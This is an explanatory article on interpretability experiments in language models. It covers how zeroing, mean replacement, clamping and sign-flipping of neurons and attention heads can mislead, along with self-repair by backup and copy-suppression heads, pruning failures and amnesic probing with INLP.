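The factor σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so SiLU shrinks negative values without removing them. GELU has almost the same shape. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced it as a function that weights inputs by their magnitude, whereas ReLU gates them by their sign.

| Pre-activation | −10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
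|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| SiLU | −0.0005 | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 3.93 |

ReLU outputs zero for pre-activations of both −4 and −1, so later layers can't distinguish them. SiLU outputs −0.07 and −0.27. Its output is lowest, at about −0.28, when the pre-activation is near −1.3, and rises back towards zero as the pre-activation falls further. Zero lies between SiLU's outputs for −1 and 1, well inside the neuron's ordinary range.

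In Llama and many other recent models, each neuron takes two weighted sums. It passes one of them, the gate, through SiLU and multiplies the result by the other. The neuron then scales a fixed output vector by this product and adds it to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a slightly negative gate reverses the sign of what the neuron adds.

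Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open language model, that often makes the word "again" less likely. After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron's gate is slightly negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely. With ReLU, the neuron would add nothing there. They inferred this from the neuron's weights and activations and did not intervene on it, so the example doesn't show how much the model's prediction depends on the neuron.

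### English neurons that zeroing misses

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows how misleading the result of zeroing a neuron can be. The study looks for neurons that respond differently to different languages, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Earlier methods counted a neuron as active whenever its gate output was positive, and picked neurons that were active mostly in one language. This rule misses a neuron whose output is near zero in English and clearly positive in every other language.

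The new method compares whole distributions. The researchers recorded each neuron's gate output on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. For every pair of languages, they calculated the overlap, which is the area that the two distributions share. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. If a neuron's outputs were spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2 in English and from 0.1 to 0.5 in French, the overlap would be 0.25.

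They then split the seven languages into two groups, choosing the split that made the largest overlap between the groups as small as possible. The smaller group became the neuron's language set. They kept the neuron only if that largest overlap was below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama. This gave 2,972 single-language neurons, 188 of them for English.

The researchers tested the English neurons by replacing each one's gate output with its mean over the six other languages. Llama's loss on English text rose by 1.47 on unseen Wikipedia articles and by 1.87 on FLORES+, a translation benchmark. A rise of 1.47 means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to less than a quarter of what it had been. Accuracy in English also fell by 6.6 percentage points on a reading test and 12 points on school mathematics problems.

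An appendix repeats the Wikipedia test with zeroing, on the same neurons.

| Model | English neurons | Rise in English loss: zeroing | Rise in English loss: mean of the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 152 | 0.009 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-4B | 120 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

An experimenter who only zeroed these neurons would conclude that they do nothing for English, because zero is close to their normal output on English text. In Llama, the English neurons' average output is 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, and 70 percent of them have a negative mean on English. A typical English neuron's mean on English is about half a standard deviation from zero and about 1.6 standard deviations from its mean on other languages.

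For a neuron with a mean output of −0.2 on English, a mean of 0.44 on other languages and a standard deviation of 0.4, zeroing raises the output on an average English token by 0.2, to a value it often has on English text. Mean replacement raises it by 0.64, to a value typical of other languages. Zeroing removes the neuron's variation from one English word to the next, but leaves the output near the level that distinguishes English from other languages. Zeroing therefore mainly tests the variation within English text, which has little effect on the model, while mean replacement also tests the overall level, which has a large effect.

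The gap is larger than distance alone would explain. In the example, mean replacement moves the output 3.2 times as far as zeroing does. If the loss grew with the square of the shift, the damage would be about ten times as large, but in Llama it was more than 130 times as large. The direction of the shift probably explains part of the rest. Mean replacement moves all 188 neurons towards their non-English levels, so later layers receive a consistent signal that the text is not English. Zeroing raises the neurons whose English mean is negative and lowers the others, which produces no such signal.

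Li and Janson's search for the least damaging constant would not solve this problem if it used only English text. Zero is itself a constant, so the best constants could raise the English loss by no more than 0.011. The search would also have to include other languages, where a value near the English mean would be wrong.

Mean replacement has the reverse weakness. Here it amounts to what Li and Janson call spoofing, so the rise of 1.47 may be much larger than the rise from losing information about the language. To test whether any shift of this size would do the same harm, the researchers moved randomly chosen neurons, matched in number and layer, by the same number of standard deviations. English loss rose by only 0.010, so it matters which neurons are moved. But random neurons don't carry consistent information about language, so this control can't show whether the harm comes from missing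 information or false information.

A steering test gives better evidence that the model uses these neurons as a language signal. The researchers tried to make Llama switch from English to another language by setting English neurons to their non-English means and the target language's neurons to their usual values in that language. When they moved the English neurons with negative means on English, 75 percent of the outputs were in the target language. Moving the English neurons with positive means gave 15 percent, and moving the 61 English neurons found by an earlier method gave 1 percent. For switching to English, the positive-mean neurons did better than the negative-mean ones, at 96 percent against 71 percent. A search that counts only positive outputs would have missed most of the neurons that matter for switching from English to another language.

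The distance from zero doesn't explain all the results in the appendix. Llama's 616 Spanish neurons have an average output of 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on other languages, so zeroing and mean replacement should do nearly the same thing. Yet zeroing raised the Spanish loss by 0.165 and mean replacement raised it by 1.843. For French the figures were 0.297 and 1.208. Zero and the replacement value may be far apart for a few neurons, which an average over hundreds wouldn't show. Later layers may also respond differently to a slightly negative gate than to a gate of zero.

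### Removing only the negative values

In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B use small negative values. They chose neurons whose pre-activations across ordinary text differed most from a bell curve, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs.

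One such neuron, in the smaller model Pythia 1.4B, separates words like "for" and "the". Kong and colleagues looked at the ten pairs of similar inputs that the neuron drove furthest apart. In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative, so ReLU would have turned both into zero, even though one was much more negative than the other.

The intervention clamped negative pre-activations to zero in chosen neurons, about 1 percent of those in every layer, and left positive values unchanged. SiLU never goes below −0.28, so each clamp directly changed its own neuron's gate output by at most 0.28. Even so, clamping 2 percent of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5 percent doubled Qwen's. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and a perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

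A model that predicts text badly will probably also do worse on grammar tests, so a fall in grammar scores wouldn't show that the neurons have a special role in grammar. Kong and colleagues therefore built a control that matched the overall damage. They clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, adding more neurons until perplexity rose as much as it had for the top 1 percent. This required clamping the bottom 40 percent of neurons in Llama, 50 percent in Mistral and 20 percent in Qwen.

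BLiMP and TSE test grammar with pairs of sentences, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. The model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Eight other tests cover reading, science, common sense and truthfulness. The table shows the change in scores in percentage points, with those eight tests averaged.

| Model | Neurons clamped | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
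|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | top 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama | matched control | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral | top 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral | matched control | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen | top 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen | matched control | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral this is a double dissociation, a pattern neuropsychologists look for in patients with brain damage. One kind of damage impairs ability X more than the other kind does, and the other kind impairs ability Y more. If only the first half were true, X might just be more fragile than Y. When both are true, a difference in fragility alone can't explain the results.

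Qwen doesn't show the pattern. Clamping its top 1 percent of neurons did slightly more harm than the control on the other tests as well as on grammar. Kong and colleagues note that the grammar scores still suffered more, but this is only a single dissociation, and fragility could still explain it.

The grammar result is also narrow. TSE, where Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, tests three kinds of dependency: agreement between subject and verb, words such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. Clamping the neurons in only the first four layers of Llama raised errors on the third kind by 20 percent. Scores on BLiMP, which covers 67 types of contrast, fell by only a few points. The control also removed only negative values, and it lowered Llama's scores on the other tests by 10.6 points, so negative values evidently carry information about much more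 than grammar.

### A trained model's dependence on negative values

The clamp shows what a finished model relies on, which can differ from what a model needs to do the task. Lomeli and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch with different activation functions. Loss on unseen text was 2.122 with SiLU and 2.161 with ReLU. A hybrid that used SiLU for negative values and ReLU for positive ones reached 2.124, so the negative side accounts for nearly all of the difference between SiLU and ReLU.

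Even that small benefit may come partly from easier training. ReLU is flat below zero, so a neuron that gets stuck there receives no gradient to update its weights. Doubling perplexity adds about 0.69 to the loss. Removing the negative values from 2 percent of a finished model's neurons therefore raised the loss far more than training a different model without them does.

Models can also adapt to ReLU later in training. When Lomeli and colleagues switched from SiLU to ReLU near the end of training, the loss jumped and then quickly recovered. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports a similar recovery in Llama and Falcon after a short period of further training with ReLU.

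The same holds for large positive values. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) set large positive gate values to zero in small models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, which raised the loss by 0.40 and 0.96. Capping the values instead raised it by 0.03 and 0.12, partly because a capped value still counts as high. When they trained models with a gate that could not produce large values, the final loss was within about 0.1 percent of the ordinary models' loss, so the large values were necessary only to models that had learned to use them.

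### What flipping the sign adds

Clamping removes both the size and the sign of a negative value, so it can't show which of the two the model uses. In an appendix, Kong and colleagues compared the perplexity after each of four changes to the activation function of the neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances. The table gives the gate output for three pre-activations.

| Change | At −4 | At −1 | At 3 |
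|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 | −0.27 | 2.86 |
| Zero the negative values | 0 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Use ReLU for the positive values | −0.07 | −0.27 | 3 |
| Zero the positive values | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Flip the sign of the negative outputs | 0.07 | 0.27 | 2.86 |

Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive values made very little difference, so SiLU's slight curve above zero is unimportant here. Zeroing the positive values did more damage than zeroing the negative ones, which is unsurprising because the positive values are much larger. But when the researchers changed 2 percent of neurons, flipping the negative outputs did more damage than zeroing the positive ones, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2277.

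That is a rise of about 5.9 in the loss, roughly eight times the 0.69 rise when the clamp doubled perplexity at 2 percent in Llama and Mistral. The flip moves each output twice as far as zeroing does, so if the loss grew with the square of the shift, the flip would do about four times the damage. Errors that build up from layer to layer could explain the extra damage.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. They point out that the flip keeps the size of each output, and so largely preserves the overall scale that the model's normalisation steps depend on. A change of scale is therefore unlikely to have caused the damage. The flip can still change the length of the combined output, though, because contributions that used to cancel may now add together.

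The flip reverses the sign of negative outputs only, so it amounts to taking the absolute value of the output. An output of 0.27 could now come from a pre-activation of −1 or of about 0.44, and later layers receive the same value in either case. The flip loses some information about the sign, but only for outputs below 0.28, and it preserves the magnitudes of negative outputs.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) draws a distinction much like the one between deletion and spoofing, and its results show how much damage unusual values can do. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token with 60 percent accuracy. Replacing the values of half its attention neurons lowered accuracy to 51 percent with each neuron's most common value, 50 percent with its mean, 48 percent with zero, and 27 percent with values taken from random characters. None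 of these replacements carries information about the current text, so the differences come from the values themselves.

By the same reasoning, most of the flip's extra damage over zeroing probably comes from the values it supplies. Each flipped output is ordinary on its own, because these gates also produce small positive values on other inputs, but the combination is new. In a model the size of Llama, 2 percent is about 9,000 neurons, and the flip makes each one's gate output positive whenever it would have been negative, so a gated neuron that was adding a little support for a word now subtracts it.

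Flipping the small negative values shows that their sign matters to what later layers compute, which clamping them does not show. If later layers treated these values as zero, or responded only to their size, flipping them would do little harm, but it did enormous harm. The size of the harm is a poor measure of how much the model normally gains from these values, because much of it comes from false signals that no ordinary input would produce.

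A fairer test of the sign would replace each negative output with another negative output from the same neuron, taken from a different word. This would change the sizes but keep the signs. If it did far less damage than the flip, that would be good evidence that the sign carries most of the information. The flip also can't test the link with grammar, because a model with a perplexity of 2277 can hardly predict text at all and would probably fail most tests, whether or not they involved grammar.

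## Backup heads and heads that oppose the answer

In the GPT-2 circuit that picks "Mary" over "John", three name-mover heads do much of the final copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that disabling all three moved the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Most of the model's preference for "Mary" survived because later heads changed their outputs.

In self-repair, later components partly compensate for a disabled one within a single run, without retraining. If an experimenter overwrites the output of a head in layer 9, the residual stream that layer 10 reads lacks that head's contribution. Heads and neurons in the remaining layers compute from the altered stream, and some of them add more to the answer's score or subtract less from it. The final score therefore falls by less than the disabled head had been adding.

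Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred token.

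In most layers, the total effect of disabling the layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer deletes what it writes and may also disrupt later layers. When they disabled attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the preferred token's score, also responded by lowering it less once an attention layer that supported the token was gone. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

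Later components can leave an earlier one with no total effect on the output. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, a later component either always cancels x or supplies x's value when x is missing. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but x contributes to the output only in the second, where the later component acts as a backup.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training produced the backup heads in GPT-2. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

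Rushing and Nanda tested single heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They resampled each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

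Part of the effect came from the final rescaling, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The first term offsets more than half of the loss, even though no other head or neuron changes its output.

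Removing one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens it supported most, shrank S 91 percent of the time under resampling, 99 percent under mean replacement and 100 percent under zeroing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They treat that figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Zeroing can change the length of the stream the most, so it is the most likely to produce apparent repair that is not evidence of backup components. Holding S at its normal value during the test removes the problem.

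### Heads that lower the likely answer's score

Wang and colleagues called the heads that make the right name less likely negative name movers. Later research explained the strongest of them, head 7 in layer 10, as copy suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Earlier heads raise the score of a name that appears in the text. The suppressing head detects which name they favour, attends back to that name and lowers its score. Without the earlier heads' signal, it attends about equally to both names.

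Copy suppression works against the right answer on the name task, but it can help on general text because models tend to assign too much probability to words that have already appeared, and it corrects some of that excess.

Removing a supporting head therefore has a side effect. The suppressing head has less to suppress, so it subtracts less, and the score recovers a little without any backup. Gupta and colleagues separate the two kinds of repair with an exact sum:

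fall in logit difference = support removed − suppression released − extra support from other components − effect of rescaling.

Zeroing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, led to a total repair of 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from suppressing heads opposing the right name less, 0.51 from other heads and MLP layers, and the remaining 0.14 from rescaling. The suppressing heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits before the removal, so most of their opposition disappeared.

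The balance between backup heads and suppressing heads changes with model size. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on six Pythia models, removing enough heads from each model to take away about 0.8 logits of support. They then repeated the test while holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs, and again while holding the suppressing heads too.

| Model | Support removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
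|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model the logit difference rose slightly, so someone looking only at the output would conclude that the removed heads did nothing. In the 12B model it fell by about two thirds of the lost support. Much of this contrast comes from the suppressing heads, which normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has little suppression to release when the other heads are removed.

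The 12B model still has working backup heads, since holding them fixed raised the damage by 0.30. Yet all the other attention heads together added only 0.07 on balance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in some heads may cancel changes in others, but they haven't tested this.

Self-repair also occurs when heads are impaired but still running. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the 410M model to 4-bit numbers. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

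### An illustrative circuit with three heads

In an example with invented numbers, a supporting head S adds 4 to the logit difference. An opposing head O writes minus half of what S writes. A backup head B writes 1 if S's output is zero or negative, and 0 otherwise. There is no rescaling.

| Intervention | S | O | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
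| Negate S | −4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero S, hold O and B at their normal outputs | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Zero O | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Negate O | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Zero or negate B | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero S and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head S contributes 4 logits to the logit difference, but zeroing it lowers the difference by only 1, and the model still answers correctly. The other 3 logits are offset because the opposing head O stops subtracting 2 and the backup head B contributes 1 more.

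Negating S makes the answer wrong. The change in S's direct contribution alone should lower the logit difference by 8, but the difference falls by only 3 because O now opposes the wrong answer and adds 2 to the right one. O counters S in this circuit, and whether that helps or harms the answer depends on what S writes.

Negation has three times the total effect of zeroing, not twice, because B responds the same way to a missing signal and a reversed one. If B instead wrote 1 logit for every 4 that S lost, it would write 2 under negation, the logit difference would be 0, and the ratio would be exactly two.

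The backup head B normally outputs zero, so zeroing its output or reversing its sign changes nothing, and B appears to have no function. Its effect is visible only if head S is removed first. Zeroing S alone lowers the score by 1 and zeroing B alone leaves it unchanged, but zeroing both lowers it by 2.

The GPT-2 circuit behaves similarly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the three name movers together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Its method ranks heads by how much their importance grows after the name movers are removed. This ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.941, well above earlier rankings based on removing one head at a time. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, the score averaged 0.40, no better than chance. The backups therefore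 respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to general damage.

### Whether backups switch on or were opposing all along

As the signal changes, the backup head switches on at a threshold, while the opposing head responds in proportion. Zeroing the signal alone can't distinguish these patterns because it tests only one altered value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changes the signal in steps.

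For the name task, they took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name plays which role. For each of two name movers, they recorded the output on both prompts and found the midpoint. A dose of +1 is the original output, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the output from the other prompt. Moving from +1 to −1 therefore reflects the output about the midpoint, but still ends at a value the head produces on a real prompt.

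They then measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose.

A negative slope means that the head helps the right answer more as the name movers' signal weakens. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven of these fitted the line, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.886, while the steepest backup head had a slope of −0.127.

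Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the later heads were already opposing the name movers and ablation releases that opposition. Their evidence supports this well for the copy-suppression head, but it supports a weaker claim for the backup heads. Suppose a backup's contribution is 0.1 − 0.1 × dose. It contributes nothing in the intact model (dose +1), 0.1 at dose 0, and 0.2 at dose −1. The slope is negative even though the head opposes nothing in the intact model. A negative slope shows that a backup responds gradually to the missing signal, which counts against a sudden switch, but it can't show that the backup was subtracting beforehand.

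The straight line is also only an approximation. The doses used to check it lay between the doses used to fit it, so a smooth curve could have passed the same check. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurements from the intact model, two of the seven slopes were no longer statistically significant.

### Writers and cancellers

Opposing heads also occur in tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Researchers can extract a function vector from such prompts. This activation represents the task and can make a model perform it elsewhere, such as producing an antonym without any examples. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined the heads that might supply this task information and found that many of them work against the right answer.

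Wang tested three Pythia models on prompts containing four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B, and a fifth pair for the model to label. The model had to infer the rule, such as A if the sum is above 7 and B otherwise. One family of rules used mostly comparisons, and the other used remainders after division. Wang tested heads individually and sorted them into writers, which support the right label, and cancellers, which suppress it. Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts.

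| Model and rules | Change in logit difference: zero writers | Zero cancellers | Zero both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparisons | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, remainders | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Pythia-1B, remainders | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rules, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models started with low accuracy. In the first row of the table, it rose from 54.6 to 61.4 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Mean replacement of the cancellers also raised the logit difference every time, but it changed accuracy by anywhere from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

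The first row shows how an ablation can hide two large effects. Someone who zeroed all fourteen heads together would see no average change and might dismiss the whole group. Accuracy and the logit difference can also move in opposite directions. In the second row, zeroing both groups lowered the average logit difference but raised accuracy by 8.4 points, because small increases in the logit difference corrected some wrong answers, while larger decreases elsewhere left the answers unchanged.

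These cancellers seem to work differently from the copy-suppression head. In every case, the effect of removing the writers and cancellers together was within 0.09 of the sum of the effects of removing each group separately. If the cancellers mainly responded to the writers, removing the writers would already eliminate the cancellers' effect, and the joint effect would differ greatly from that sum. The two groups therefore appear to have opposing effects that are largely independent, and their near-cancellation is not self-repair.

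Heads that oppose the right answer on one task may support it on another. One group suppressed the right answer on a rule task and on naming capital cities, but supported it when Wang tested the group on antonyms.

### Damage that silences a circuit or reverses it

Permanent damage to a model's weights can produce losses and reversals similar to those in the experiments so far, which mostly overwrote activations while the model ran. Pruning deletes parts of a trained model so that it needs fewer resources to run, and engineers often judge the result by accuracy or perplexity. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 in twelve ways and checked the effect on the name circuit. They chose the parts to remove either at random or by the size of their weights. The table shows the intact model and three models pruned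 by size, with perplexity measured on simple children's stories.

| Parts removed | Logit difference | Accuracy | Name movers' direct contribution | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.942 | 94.8% | +3.58 | 11.5 |
| 50% of attention heads | −0.199 | 45.7% | 0 | 41.2 |
| 30% of MLP neurons | −2.475 | 17.7% | −1.10 | 74.6 |
| 70% of MLP neurons | −0.692 | 42.2% | −0.16 | 18,934 |

With half of the heads removed, the model chose between the names almost at random. The removed heads included all the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers, so self-repair could not compensate for the loss.

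Removing 30 percent of the neurons left all 26 heads of the circuit in place but reversed their effect. The damaged model's accuracy was 17.7 percent, far below chance, so it still distinguished the two names but usually preferred the wrong one. Heavier pruning brought the logit difference back towards zero as the model became less able to distinguish the names.

The pruned model's reversed behavior resembles the effect of negating its name movers, but the cause is different. Negation would make each name mover subtract the name it attends to. In the pruned model, the name movers still added that name, but they attended to the wrong one. One of them gave 65 percent of its attention to the repeated name and 5 percent to the correct name. A head's negative contribution alone therefore doesn't show whether its output is reversed or it is working normally on misleading input.

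The negative name movers also reversed, from −2.09 to about +0.48. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as further harm, but a positive contribution supports the right name. Copy suppression would produce this result, because once the name movers favour "John", a head that lowers the favoured name helps "Mary", as O did when S was negated. The real backup heads added to the error, whereas B had helped. Their contribution went from +0.43 to −0.51.

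It is less clear why the pruning misdirected the heads. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that it removed the largest neurons, which supplied information the heads needed to find the right name. But they describe their method as removing the neurons with the smallest input weights.

Perplexity was a poor indicator of the reversal. Removing 30 percent of the heads at random raised perplexity to 140.1, nearly twice the reversed model's, but the logit difference fell only to −0.706. Which parts are vulnerable also depends on the task. When GPT-2 had to complete a range of years with a later year, a task that relies more on MLP layers, removing 30 percent of the neurons by size lowered the logit difference from 2.855 to −0.580, while removing 30 percent of the heads by size lowered it to 1.197.

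### Whether a head is necessary, or the only one

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often conclude too much from experiments like these. If changing a set of components changes a behaviour, this shows that intervening on them can alter the behaviour on average over the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the behaviour needs those components or that only they can produce it. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

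On this account, calling a component necessary is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input if the component had been disabled. The claim has no definite meaning until the researcher says what else stays fixed. Claiming that the component is the only route to a result requires ruling out other routes.

GPT-2 mostly keeps its preference for "Mary" without the name movers, so they aren't necessary when later heads are free to respond. They may be necessary if those heads are held at their normal outputs. In the three-head example, zeroing S leaves a logit difference of 1 when later heads can respond and −2 when their outputs are fixed, so S is necessary for the right answer only when they are fixed. The name movers aren't unique in either case, because there are eight backup heads.

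Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary interventions cannot establish necessity, because it concerns an alternative outcome for the same input. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment, but a smaller one for language models. McGrath and colleagues point out that experimenters know every parameter of a language model, and they can run the same prompt again with one component changed. Once they have chosen the replacement value and what to hold fixed, they can test necessity directly on that prompt. It remains hard to show that a set of components is unique, because the number of possible alternatives is enormous.

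Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe a head that passes a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity. In each of three fully trained Pythia models, they found the head that most weakened the preference for the right name when its output was replaced with its mean. This head helps the model answer correctly by lowering the score of the repeated name. In the 160M model, replacing its output reduced the logit difference by 2.66, from 3.79, but the model still chose the right name 78 percent of the time. After the same replacement, the 410M and 1B models chose correctly 90 and 99 percent of the time. The head contributes much of the preference's size, but most right answers don't depend on it.

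Early in training, the same models prefer the repeated name for a time. Heads that copy this name are already working, while the suppressing head does almost nothing. Dahiya and Blondin gave the early 160M model the suppressing head's fully trained weights and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference went from −0.753 to +0.849, and accuracy rose from 32 to 69 percent. The trained head was therefore enough to reverse the early model's average preference, although it closed only 35 percent of the gap to the fully trained model.

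## Erasing a grammatical property or replacing it with its opposite

Heads and neurons are parts of a model's architecture, so researchers know where they are before they know what they do. But a researcher who suspects that a model tracks a grammatical property, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, must find the directions that carry this information before interfering with them. The researcher can then erase the property or replace it with its opposite. Erasure tests whether the model does worse without the property. Replacement allows a more specific prediction, such as that the model will write "are" where it would have written "is".

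### Finding and erasing the directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. For a property with two values, it learns a direction w and, ignoring a constant term, predicts one value for an activation h when h·w is positive and the other when it is negative. Projecting out w makes h·w zero for every activation, so the probe can no longer tell the two values apart.

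A new probe can often still find the property after one direction is removed, because other directions may also carry part of it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a probe, project out its direction, train another probe on what remains, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier at first perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small non-linear network still reached 85 percent, because INLP erases only what a linear classifier can find.

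*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical information that probes find in it. BERT is a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and its base version stores 768 numbers per token. The researchers erased one property at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, BERT was right 94.1 percent of the time when the word itself was visible in the input.

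One control removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. Another restored the true labels and retrained the output layer, to test whether the missing property could account for the damage.

| Property erased | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
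| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, yet erasing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that later parts of the model use the information it detects. Erasing the broad part of speech did cause harm, of the kind one would expect from losing that information. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the erasure lowered its accuracy by 66 percentage points on determiners such as "a" but by only 9 on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

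The first row is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional representation leaves very little of it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests, and INLP had to remove 779 directions for grammatical role and 765 for detailed part of speech. Removing random directions instead left accuracies of 4.7 and 4.9 percent, lower than the 8.7 and 14.6 percent left by removing the learned ones. 779 random directions span all 768 dimensions, so removing them wipes out the whole representation. The learned directions must overlap, or removing them would do the same. With so little left in either case, the comparison can't show whether BERT uses these properties.

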